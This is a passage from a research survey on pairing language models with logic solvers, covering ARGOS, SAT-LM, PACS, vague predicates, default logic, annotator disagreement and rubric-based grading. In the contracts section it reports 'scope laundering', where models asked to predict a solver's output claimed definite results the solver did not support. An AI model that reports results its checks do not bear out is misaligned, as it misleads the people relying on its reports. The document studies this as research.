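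The table gives the results with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The voting column shows results for self-consistency with 20 chains of thought, which uses about as much compute as ARGOS, which averages 18.4 chains per question. CLUTRR contains questions about family relationships in short stories.

| Test set | SAT-LM | Chain-of-thought | Vote over 20 chains | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 35% | 76% | 81% | 83% |
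| e-SNLI | 49% | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| QuAIL | 53% | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| FOLIO | 43% | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| CLUTRR | 50% | 68% | 69% | 76% |
| PrOntoQA | 50% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

Ye and colleagues' SAT-LM pipeline translates a problem into constraints and has a solver find the answer. Its accuracy gap with chain-of-thought is 41 points on CosmosQA, 39 on e-SNLI and 12 on QuAIL.

ARGOS closes the gap on every dataset, but plain voting also closes it on CosmosQA and e-SNLI. With the larger model, Llama 3 70B, ARGOS and voting both score 90% on CosmosQA, and voting leads 99% to 98% on e-SNLI. ARGOS has a clearer advantage on QuAIL, FOLIO and CLUTRR. With the larger model, its lead over voting falls from 14 points to five on QuAIL and from ten to three on FOLIO, but rises from seven to nine on CLUTRR.

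The logic sets are also small. FOLIO has 108 questions here, so even the ten-point lead is only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. PrOntoQA has 59, so a two-point difference is a single question.

### Why SAT-LM scores below 50%

The 35% result on CosmosQA looks worse than random guessing, which would average 50% on true/false questions. Accuracy is probably this low because of how the experimenters scored questions that the solver could not settle, which Cotnareanu and colleagues do not describe.

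If Cotnareanu and colleagues had counted the questions the solver could not settle as wrong, it must have settled at least half of the CLUTRR questions correctly. That is hard to believe, because they had withheld the kinship rules it needed. Random guessing would not explain the 35% score either, unless the sample was very small. A fixed default answer fits better. For example, if the solver settles almost nothing and every unsettled question is marked "false", its score will be close to the share of questions whose correct answer is "false". About half of the CLUTRR statements were made true, so this default would give the observed 50%.

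SAT-LM's scores and confidence intervals are also identical for all three language models in the comparison. The translations were fixed in advance and the solver is deterministic, so Llama and Mistral did not contribute to SAT-LM's answers.

The 41-point gap on CosmosQA is only a rough measure of the harm from missing premises, because it depends on what happens when the solver cannot settle a question. With a solver that settled no questions, the gap would be 76 points if blanks counted as wrong, 26 if the pipeline guessed at random, and zero if it fell back on chain-of-thought. The evidence is firmer that the solver could seldom settle these questions from the text alone.

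Ye and colleagues' own results are easier to interpret because they report unanswered questions separately. On CLUTRR, with Codex, SAT-LM answered 76.0% of questions and got 89.9% of those right. It left the other 24.0% unanswered because the formulas were contradictory (15.5% of all questions), allowed more than one answer (5.0%), or led to an error or a time-out (3.5%). If unanswered questions count as wrong, SAT-LM scored 68.3% and chain-of-thought 40.8%, which puts the solver 27.5 points ahead on the same test set where it is 18 points behind in the table above.

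The two versions use different models and formats, with Ye and colleagues asking for the name of the relationship, but kinship rules probably matter most. Cotnareanu and colleagues note that symbolic systems usually get a handwritten list of these rules for CLUTRR. The programs that Ye and colleagues print contain only the relationships in the story, for example that Arlene is Jeff's wife. This suggests that their software supplied the rules too.

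SAT-LM can also fill in premises during translation, if the translating model is free to add them. BoardgameQA, a set of logic problems about board games, sometimes requires background knowledge, such as the fact that red is a primary colour. Codex added facts like this to its formulas unprompted, and SAT-LM scored 79.4%, against 60.7% for chain-of-thought. Cotnareanu and colleagues fixed the translations, so they tested a more literal and weaker version of the system.

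### How far the test sets favour ARGOS

The solver fails on the three logic sets partly because Cotnareanu and colleagues altered the problems to leave out premises it needs. They deleted random rules from PrOntoQA and withheld the kinship rules from CLUTRR. For FOLIO, human annotators replaced some phrases with equivalents, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player", so that the solver needed an extra rule linking the two. They discarded problems that did not change in the intended way. These results show what happens when a premise is missing, but not how often premises are missing in practice.

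Results on FOLIO without these edits provide some evidence. Liu and colleagues ran LINC on 135 of its questions and got 45.2% with GPT-3.5 and 55.6% with GPT-4, compared with 81.2% and 85.3% for chain-of-thought. They attribute the gap to information lost in translation but give no breakdown, so some of it may come from syntax errors or from formulas that misstate the text.

CosmosQA, QuAIL and e-SNLI needed no deletions, because their questions already depend on unstated knowledge. But recasting them as true/false removed a kind of question on which a cautious solver could do well. In the original e-SNLI, "unknown" is the correct answer for some pairs, but Cotnareanu and colleagues kept only the pairs with a definite answer, so "unknown" is never correct in their version of the task.

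ARGOS also gets many of its answers from the vote, which is ordinary chain-of-thought with extra premises in the prompt. Without the vote, accuracy fell from 81% to 59% on FOLIO and from 76% to 72% on CLUTRR. Only this solver-only version is a constrained pipeline, and it scored nine points below single-chain reasoning on FOLIO and four points above it on CLUTRR, where the missing premises all follow the regular pattern of kinship rules. The researchers did not test this version on CosmosQA, QuAIL or e-SNLI, so it remains unclear whether generated premises would let a solver answer everyday questions by itself.

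The added premises seem to make voting more accurate. On CLUTRR with the 70-billion-parameter model, ARGOS corrected 112 answers that plain voting got wrong and got 35 wrong that plain voting got right. The choice of premises matters less than the design suggests, at least on FOLIO. When the researchers removed both the scoring and the backbone and let the model build rules on randomly chosen statements, accuracy fell from 81% to 76%, still above the 71% for voting alone.

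### When translation is imperfect

Because real systems have to handle bad translations into logic, Cotnareanu and colleagues retested ARGOS with Llama 3 8B, this time including questions whose translation had failed. Accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on QuAIL. QuAIL comes partly from web forums and wikis, and some of its passages contain stray timestamps or formatting code, which makes them harder to translate than FOLIO's clean sentences.

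The vote probably reduces these losses, since a chain of thought can still use the original wording when the formulas are useless. A pipeline that relied on the solver alone would not have this fallback.

In the later experiments by Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, ARGOS with Llama 3 8B again scored 73% on QuAIL, and voting scored 70%. ARGOS's lead had fallen from 14 points to three, which is within the margin of error. On DisambQA, a set of questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, ARGOS with Llama 3.3 70B scored 83%, below both a single chain of thought (89%) and voting (92%).

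A better model can also make up much of the difference. Voting with gpt-oss-120b, an open model trained to reason at length, scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QuAIL, while ARGOS with Llama 3.3 70B scored 80% on both.

### Narrower ways of adding statements

LLM-Tres, which Toroghi and colleagues introduced in 2024, also has a language model supply missing rules, but it considers only rules that lead from one statement already in the problem to another. It gives each rule a probability, multiplies the probabilities along a proof, and chooses the answer with the most probable proof. In the fox example, LLM-Tres could not introduce the idea of reflecting sunlight, because neither the passage nor the question mentions it.

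Logic-of-Thought (Liu et al.) adds only statements that already follow from the text. A model extracts the "if-then" sentences, and a program derives more from them using three laws of logic. For example, if people without keyboarding skills cannot use a computer, and people who cannot use a computer cannot write essays on a word processor, the program derives that anyone who can write essays on a word processor has keyboarding skills. The model then reasons freely from the original text and this added sentence.

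| Test set (Llama 3 8B) | LLM-Tres | Logic-of-Thought, 20 chains | Vote over 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| e-SNLI | 51% | 76% | 96% |
| QuAIL | 60% | 56% | 68% |
| FOLIO | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| CLUTRR | 51% | 70% | 69% |
| PrOntoQA | 83% | 97% | 95% |

LLM-Tres scores close to chance on CLUTRR because kinship rules usually need two conditions. Inferring that Ann is Carol's mother, for example, requires knowing that Ann is Beth's mother and that Beth is Carol's sister. On FOLIO, where rules with one condition are generally enough, LLM-Tres scored four points higher than the solver-only version of ARGOS. ARGOS searches more widely, so it can reach more premises but can also miss the right one in more ways.

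For Logic-of-Thought, the last two columns use the same number of chains, so the difference between them is a fairly direct measure of the deduced statements' effect. On the logic sets, that difference is at most two points either way. On the other three, the deduced statements lower accuracy by six to 20 points. They contain no new information about the world, and on short everyday texts they may mostly distract the model or introduce extraction errors. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on five logic sets, the method usually helped, but adding it to chain-of-thought on FOLIO raised accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.5% with GPT-4 and lowered it slightly with GPT-3.5.

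### What happens to the guarantee

When a model supplies premises, the solver's answer follows from both the text and those premises. To trust the answer, a reader has to check every premise the model supplied, including questionable ones such as the step from a white fox to the colour white.

ARGOS leaves the query out of its prompts for generating and scoring rules, which makes it harder for the model to pick premises that suit an answer it is already biased towards. However, the model also cannot target the specific missing fact. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues criticise ARGOS for generating rules with little regard for their usefulness, and note that true but irrelevant rules sometimes misdirect the chains of thought.

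The researchers examined correct answers on FOLIO and judged the reasoning sound in 85% of cases for ARGOS and 72% for chain-of-thought. Whenever the solver had settled the question, the added premises were correct, useful and new, which suggests that they are reliable in those cases. When the answer comes from the vote, there is no guarantee that the premises are reliable.

Common sense can also conflict with the text. In one problem that ARGOS had trouble with, Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, all tigers are cats, no cats are dogs, and all huskies are dogs. A solver limited to the text would correctly conclude that Fido is not a husky. But Fido is a typical dog's name, and a model asked about Fido without context classifies him as a dog. Adding that as a premise would contradict the text, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that Fido is a husky.

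Recording where each premise came from can keep some of the guarantee. *VeriCoT* describes a system that translates a finished chain of thought into logic, identifies the premises each step relies on, and labels them as coming from the context or from common sense. One premise it labels as common sense is that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. If the system cannot express the chain in logic, it reports that the chain is unverifiable.

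## Vague predicates and conclusions that are only probable

Some problems remain even with the missing premises supplied. In the logic behind most solvers, every statement is true or false and every conclusion is final. But "This pear is heavy" may have no definite truth value, and "Tweety flies, because birds fly" may be reasonable without being certain.

### Borderline cases and cut-offs

A vague predicate has borderline cases. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) gives the example of "tall", since some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. The meaning of "tall" also depends on a reference class, since a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (2025) points out that many vague words, including "short", "brief" and "lightweight", depend on a measurable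 quantity. A translator can therefore replace them with a number and a cut-off.

Suppose a program counts a pear as heavy if it weighs at least 200 grams. It counts a 201-gram pear as heavy but not a 199-gram one, although nobody could tell them apart by hand. With a cut-off of 190 grams both are heavy, and with 210 grams neither is. If the next rule sends heavy pears to a different box, the cut-off determines where these two go. The program no longer records that both were close to the cut-off, whereas a model reasoning in ordinary language can write "fairly heavy for a pear" and continue reasoning.

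"A reasonable time" is harder still to translate, because no single number suits every contract. If a contract requires someone to return documents within a reasonable time and the translator chooses 30 days, returning them on day 31 is a breach. But what is reasonable depends on how many documents there are and how urgently the owner needs them. *TRAVELER* (2025) describes a survey in which English speakers rated how well similar expressions, such as "recently" and "some time ago", fitted events that happened a given time ago. The ratings were on a scale because yes-or-no answers would have hidden the borderline cases.

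Defining "tall" without a cut-off can also lead to false conclusions. Given the plausible rule that anyone one millimetre shorter than a tall person is also tall, a solver could start with someone two metres tall, apply the rule 500 times and conclude that a person of 1.5 metres is tall. This is a version of the sorites, or heap, paradox.

Another option, supervaluationism, is to consider every reasonable cut-off at once. A statement counts as true if it holds under all of them, false if it holds under none, and undecided otherwise. If reasonable cut-offs for a heavy pear run from 180 to 220 grams, a 250-gram pear is heavy, a 150-gram pear is not, and a 199-gram pear is undecided. A solver could do this by treating the cut-off as a variable within that range, but it would return "unknown" for borderline pears, and the ends of the range are themselves sharp cut-offs.

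### Rules with exceptions

"Birds fly" raises a different difficulty, because its exceptions are not borderline cases. A penguin is clearly a bird and clearly does not fly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain why classical logic cannot handle this. It is monotonic, which means that

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

where Γ is the original set of premises, Δ is any set of added ones and φ is the conclusion. If "Tweety flies" follows from what a solver has, it still follows after someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Adding that penguins do not fly only produces a contradiction.

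"Some birds fly" avoids the contradiction but implies nothing about Tweety. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of translation in MALLS, a dataset for testing translators. The MALLS guidelines allowed annotators to use either "all" or "some" when a sentence contained neither, and the official formula for a sentence beginning "Birds can fly" uses "some". "Most birds fly" is not equivalent to "Birds fly" either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, although most Canadians are right-handed.

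Free-form reasoning is not always better at handling rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of reasoning with such rules, supplying all the premises. Among models that scored above 75% when they answered directly, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 11.14% on average, though the effect varied widely between models. Most models either treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or failed to separate reasonable conclusions from logically certain ones. Writing out the steps may have pushed them towards strict deduction, in which a rule with exceptions cannot prove that a particular bird flies.

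### Three probable steps

A letter posted on Monday will arrive on Tuesday if the van collects it on time, the sorting office keeps up overnight and the delivery round goes out as usual. Suppose each of these happens on 90% of days. If a translator writes all three as facts, the solver returns "true", just as it would if all three were certain.

If the steps are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 0.73. But they may share a cause. Suppose that nothing goes wrong on 80% of days, while on the other 20% snow gives each step only an even chance. Each step still holds on 90% of days (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), but the probability that all three hold is now

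0.8 × 1³ + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.825

If the three steps only ever failed together, the probability that all three hold would be 0.9, and if no two ever failed together, it would be 0.7. The separate probabilities are compatible with any value in this range. If the steps are not independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the exact answer only if each 0.9 is the probability that a step holds given that the earlier ones have held.

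The shared cause matters most when the sender learns about it. If it is snowing on Monday, the probability that the letter arrives on time falls to 0.5³ = 0.125. The solver's verdict stays "true" even if someone adds the fact that it is snowing, because the three original facts are still there. Even a perfect translator and solver would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the postal service, not the model.

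### When people disagree about what follows

Researchers have studied probable conclusions most closely in natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence usually counts as following if a typical reader of the first would infer that it is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, contrast this with the standard in formal logic, where the second sentence must be true in every possible situation in which the first is.

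Researchers asked 50 people to rate each of 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would cluster around one answer. But 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster. For instance, people split over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Allowing for more than one cluster generally predicted held-out ratings at least as well as assuming a single one. Most pairs had a single cluster, so one label is often adequate.

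In a separate test, people's ratings varied more when they saw more context. The variance rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Tiredness from reading longer texts may explain part of the increase. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people assume the same default meanings when they see little context, and that more text gives them more to interpret differently.

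Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The pairs came from SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI builds, and from MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. The new majority differed from the official label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones. According to the official label, it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". Annotators split 50 to 50 on another pair, about whether a person gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety".

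Across the full SNLI and MNLI development sets, these changes affect only about 4% and 5% of labels. Faulty labels therefore cannot explain the 39-point gap between SAT-LM and chain-of-thought on e-SNLI. They can matter for smaller gaps, especially with strong models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI answers by Llama 3.1 405B that were marked wrong and found all 40 open to interpretation. On the contested MNLI pairs, the same model scored 64.0% against the official labels and 69.7% against the new majority. This 5.6-point difference comes from the labels alone and is larger than the average accuracy gap for factored decomposition.

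Some disagreement among annotators is still error. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, traced part of it to uncertain meaning and part to annotators' biases and flaws in the task. A later dataset, VariErr, used a second round of checking to separate mistakes from real variation in 500 items, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). For pairs with real variation, the share of people who choose each label is a fairer target, but a solver that runs one translation can return only one label. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on these shares match human judgments better and predict single labels more accurately.

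### One concept, several symbols

Even a precise concept can cause trouble if the text words it in different ways. A rule about `student` does not apply to someone whom the translator has recorded as a `pupil`. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, measured the effect by rewording logic problems with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures while keeping the logic the same. They also calculated how many surplus symbols a translator used per concept:

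SDS = (1/|V|) Σ (|f(v)| − 1)

Here V is the set of concepts and f(v) is the set of symbols used for concept v. A score of 0 means each concept has one symbol, and 0.5 could mean that half the concepts have two symbols.

The table shows GPT-4's results. In the "MenTaL" columns, the model kept its own table matching phrases to symbols and revised its earlier formulas whenever that table changed.

| Test set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Accuracy, reworded with MenTaL | SDS, reworded | SDS, reworded with MenTaL |
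|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8% | 44.2% | 68.3% | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| ProverQA | 86.8% | 58.2% | 76.7% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| ProntoQA | 90.5% | 46.4% | 87.1% | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Logical Deduction | 96.0% | 72.0% | 82.8% | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| ProofWriter (Prover9) | 95.5% | 65.4% | 91.8% | 0.30 | 0.04 |

GPT-4's SDS was never above 0.06 on the original problems. Standard logic datasets repeat the same wording, which makes translation look more reliable than it would be on ordinary prose. In a pilot test, replacing names with pronouns or indirect descriptions lowered accuracy the most, by about 27 points on average. Most of the additional errors were semantic. Instructing the models to keep their symbols consistent, with examples, made no significant difference.

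Li and colleagues' main comparison covers only translation pipelines, so it does not show how much accuracy free-form chain-of-thought would lose on the reworded problems. When Brunello and colleagues gave several chat models the symbols and their meanings, the models translated individual sentences well, which suggests that choosing the symbols is a large part of what makes translation hard.

A table of symbols restores the links between sentences, but the reader then has to trust decisions about which phrases mean the same thing, and those decisions can also be matters of judgment. For the edited version of FOLIO, Cotnareanu and colleagues give the example of replacing "professor" with "teacher" and treating the two as equivalent, although many teachers are not professors.

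### Contracts and implicit assumptions

Contracts combine several of these difficulties. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) re-annotated 400 examples from ContractNLI, a dataset of statements about real non-disclosure agreements. The original labels reflected how people interpret contracts. The new ones marked a statement as "entailment" only if a clause guaranteed it without further assumptions. Of the 109 labels that changed, 89 became "neutral", including 71 that had been "entailment".

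One clause covers all information disclosed, "regardless of the way or form", and most readers would conclude that this includes information passed on in conversation. Wang and colleagues label that conclusion "neutral" because it assumes that speaking is one of the ways or forms. The standard is hard to apply even for people with training in formal reasoning. The two annotators agreed on 81% of examples, and most of their disagreements were over whether a statement followed or needed another assumption.

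The researchers then compared five models' direct answers with the output of Z3, a satisfiability checker, on the models' translations. They also asked each model to work through the formulas and predict what Z3 would return. The table gives Z3's coverage after up to three rounds of repair.

| Model | Direct answer | Solver | Coverage | Solver, answered questions | Model in place of solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
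| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 100% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 93.9% | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 84.4% | 57.2% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 76.4% | 59.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 71.3% | 59.0% | 58.6% |

The solver beat direct answers only with Claude, the one model whose programs could all be run. With the other models, unusable programs account for much of the loss, but DeepSeek and Qwen also scored lower with the solver on the questions it answered. The prompt for direct answers asked only for a classification, so they are not a full chain-of-thought baseline.

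The strict labels also favour the solver. The most common mistake in direct answers was "entailment" where the strict label was "neutral", and some of these answers would have been right under the original labels. When the solver was wrong, it usually returned "neutral" for statements that did follow. The strict labels require no unstated assumptions, so in these cases the translations must have lost a connection that was in the text.

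Replacing the solver with the model raised accuracy for every model, but the answers often did not follow from the formulas. Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when a model gave a definite result but the real solver returned "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

They propose having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the clause above, the lawyer would only have to decide whether speech counts as disclosing information. The answer would then depend explicitly on that decision, though the lawyer would still have to trust the translation of the clause.

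### Default logic

Default logic allows a program to withdraw a conclusion. In answer set programming, the kind of logic program that Clingo runs, the rule about birds becomes

`flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).`

A logic program can include the rule that X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is a penguin. Given that Tweety is a bird, the program derives that Tweety flies, but it no longer does so once someone adds `penguin(tweety)`.

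Defaults can also conflict. If Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, then there are two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in both sets, so it draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism, whereas a credulous reasoner accepts anything that holds in at least one.

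Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models write answer set programs and revise them after seeing Clingo's output. On MultiLogicNMR, which tests reasoning with defaults and exceptions, average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 90.5% for sceptical questions and from 52.9% to 81.0% for credulous ones. Four of the five models reason at length before answering, so the comparison is fairly close to one with free-form chain-of-thought. On BoardgameQA, where the problems state which rule takes priority, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4%, although the reasoning models gained four points.

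The results show that fixed steps can handle exceptions well when the problem lists them, but on everyday questions a reader has to trust that the list is complete. The rule above would imply that an ostrich can fly unless someone had listed ostriches as an exception. When two rules conflict, someone must also decide which takes priority. The system in *LOGicalThought* (2025) needs an explicit declaration that the penguin rule overrides the bird rule, and *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses a similar ranking for legal rules. Default logic also has no degrees, so a default that holds 90% of the time counts the same as one that holds 99%.

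### Degrees of truth and probabilities

Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with a degree of truth from 0 to 1. If heaviness rises evenly from 0 at 150 grams to 1 at 250 grams, the 199-gram pear is heavy to degree 0.49 and the 201-gram pear to degree 0.51. This removes the sudden change from not heavy to heavy, but a reader has to trust the curve and the rule for combining degrees. A common rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. Under that rule, "the pear is heavy and not heavy" gets 0.49 for the lighter pear, although it is a contradiction.

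The cut-off also returns if the system must finally answer yes or no. *Predicate and Set Bundles in Multi-valued Logic* (2026) proposes to solve the heap paradox by having "this is a heap" become false at some small number of grains, which is another cut-off.

Probabilities suit the letter better, because it will either arrive on Tuesday or not. A probabilistic program could include the snow, calculate a 0.825 probability of arrival, and lower it to 0.125 when snow falls. But it must specify how the steps depend on one another. A full joint distribution over n yes/no events takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, or seven for three events and 1,023 for ten. LLM-Tres avoids this by multiplying separate probabilities, but Cotnareanu and colleagues object that this assumes independence. They add that the method never defines what its probabilities refer to, which makes them closer to confidence scores.

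### Sampling different people's common sense

Cotnareanu and colleagues' own method, PACS, which they published in May 2026, gives the probabilities a definite meaning. Suppose a birthday invitation doesn't mention gifts, and the question is whether a guest should bring one. Two people can hold sensible but incompatible beliefs about this. PACS therefore aims to estimate the share of people who would answer "yes":

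AP(S, c) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ 1[S ∧ Lₖ ⊢ c]

Here S is the text, c is the statement to judge and Lₖ is one sampled set of beliefs. The term in the sum is 1 if the statement follows from the text and those beliefs, and 0 otherwise. If the total is above 0.5, the answer is "true".

To build each set of beliefs, a language model proposes several next thoughts and translates them into logic. A solver then counts how many combinations of truth values remain possible. PACS multiplies this count by the number of statements still unsettled, adds 1, and keeps the thoughts with the lowest scores because they should lead to an answer soonest. It continues from several of these thoughts at once, then takes a majority vote over the completed paths. Each new belief depends on the earlier ones, so the method doesn't need to assume that the steps are independent.

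| Test set | Chain-of-thought, 8B | Vote over 20 chains, 8B | PACS, 8B | Chain-of-thought, 70B | Vote over 20 chains, 70B | PACS, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 68% | 71% | 82% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| CosmosQA | 75% | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| QuAIL | 66% | 70% | 80% | 72% | 75% | 84% |
| DisambQA | 74% | 81% | 88% | 89% | 92% | 93% |

With both models tested, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, PACS leads voting by nine to 11 points on FOLIO and QuAIL. On CosmosQA and DisambQA, its lead with the 70B model is one point, well within the margin of error. PACS does better than ARGOS on most of these tests. Cotnareanu and colleagues attribute the weaker CosmosQA result partly to simpler questions and partly to more frequent translation mistakes.

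The test sets have one official answer per question, so these scores measure how often PACS finds that answer. They do not directly test the central idea, because they do not show whether PACS's vote shares match those of real people. The "people" in PACS are samples from one language model and may cover a narrower or different range of beliefs than real people hold. Data such as Nie and colleagues' 100 labels per pair would allow a direct comparison, but Cotnareanu and colleagues did not run one.

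PACS can represent disagreement that a single set of premises would hide, if it reports the share of votes with the verdict. Otherwise, a vote of 51 to 49 and a vote of 99 to 1 both produce "true". The reader has to trust the sampling and the translation of every thought. The solver's guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests, because in practice a path ends when the language model writes a final answer, whether or not the solver has proved it.

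## Judgment and open-ended answers

There is no short proof that an essay deserves four marks out of six, that a post is hateful, that breaking a promise was wrong, or that one translation is better than another. A constrained pipeline for such a task usually starts from a list of criteria. A language model judges each criterion, often in a separate context, and a fixed rule combines the results. The alternative is a single free-form judgment of the whole.

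Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, so they care whether the grader should judge each criterion separately or give one overall score. *Prosa* (2026), which presents a chatbot test in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that separate verdicts are better because each is simpler to give than a score combining many criteria, and because a single score hides the reasons behind it.

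### How a list of criteria can fail

Suppose a teacher grades persuasive essays for a clear thesis, accurate evidence and orderly writing. One student argues that schools should start later so that pupils sleep more. The essay accurately describes two studies of later start times, but in both, pupils went to bed later and slept no longer. The essay is clear, accurate and orderly, so it meets all three criteria, but it should fail as persuasion because its evidence undermines its thesis.

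Someone reading the whole essay would probably notice that the evidence doesn't support the thesis, but judging each criterion separately doesn't require comparing the two. The teacher could add a fourth criterion, that the evidence supports the thesis. That would catch this essay, but not one that argues well for something other than the assigned topic.

The combining rule causes a different problem. The usual rule is a weighted share of the criteria met:

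score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a medical question has one essential criterion (tell the patient to call an ambulance), two important ones and two optional ones. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets every other criterion scores 2.0/3.0 ≈ 0.67. An answer that mentions the ambulance and meets both optional criteria, but neither important one, scores 1.6/3.0 ≈ 0.53. The more dangerous answer therefore scores higher, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation, because easy criteria make up for a critical one.

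Making the ambulance compulsory would fix this example, but people also change their weights from case to case. For example, spelling matters more in a job application than in a note to a friend. Criteria with equal weights may still count unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that if a program adds up a judge's continuous scores, a criterion counts for more when the judge's scores for "met" and "not met" are further apart.

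Criteria can interact in moral judgments. A surgeon and an attacker both cut someone open, but the patient's consent changes whether the surgeon's cut wrongs the patient at all. A program that scored harm and consent separately and added the scores would not capture this interaction unless someone had written a rule for it.

Some evidence suggests that weights matter less than the criteria themselves. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts on them the same and changed only the rule a program used to combine the verdicts. No rule was consistently better, and one weighting scheme gained 0.27 percentage points with one of the judges. But these were all fixed rules, so the experiment does not show what happens when a judge can weigh the criteria differently in each case.

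### Comparing overall and separate judgments

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B either give one overall score or judge each criterion in a separate call. In one task, the models graded school essays on three topics. The other task used InFoBench, in which experts scored how well 250 model outputs followed instructions and also answered yes/no questions about each requirement.

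The table shows agreement with people's overall scores, measured by Kendall's τ. τ is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. All the prompts included three graded examples.

| Task | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, separate criteria | Llama, overall | Llama, separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |
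| Essay: argue an opinion | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essay: respond to a story | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Essay: respond to an excerpt | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |

On instructions, judging by separate criteria with examples lowered agreement by 0.126 for GPT-4o and 0.154 for Llama, compared with overall judgment. Without the examples, the differences were 0.062 and 0.049, which could be due to chance with 250 outputs. The examples may have helped overall judgments more because the examples for separate criteria used different yes/no questions from those the model had to answer. On essays, the two methods performed about equally in five of the six comparisons. Huynh and colleagues did not test any of these differences for significance.

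The exception is Llama on the opinion essays, where the criteria did not match what the human graders were scoring. The graders had instructions to ignore spelling and grammar and to consider how well the writer addressed the audience, but the list of criteria included writing conventions and left out the audience. The rule for combining essay criteria also ranked one essay above another only if the first was at least as good on every criterion and better on one, so a single unwanted criterion could block a correct ranking.

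The model's individual verdicts seem to be only part of the problem. When Huynh and colleagues ranked the InFoBench outputs by the share of "yes" answers from experts instead of the model, the ranking still agreed with the experts' own overall scores at a τ of only about 0.54. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency among the experts, and some probably comes from counting every requirement equally.

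Asking the yes/no questions in separate calls helped, however. GPT-4o's agreement with the overall scores was 0.474 with separate calls and 0.34 when it answered all the questions in one reply. For Llama, the figures were 0.421 and 0.183. The models answered "yes" too often when they gave all the answers in one reply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for a related reason, to avoid halo effects, in which an impression of one quality influences the ratings of others.

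The opposite happened with factored decomposition, where isolating subquestions lowered accuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that a judge still receives the instruction and the whole output with each question, so it loses much less context than a model answering an isolated subquestion.

### Checklists that leave the verdict to the judge

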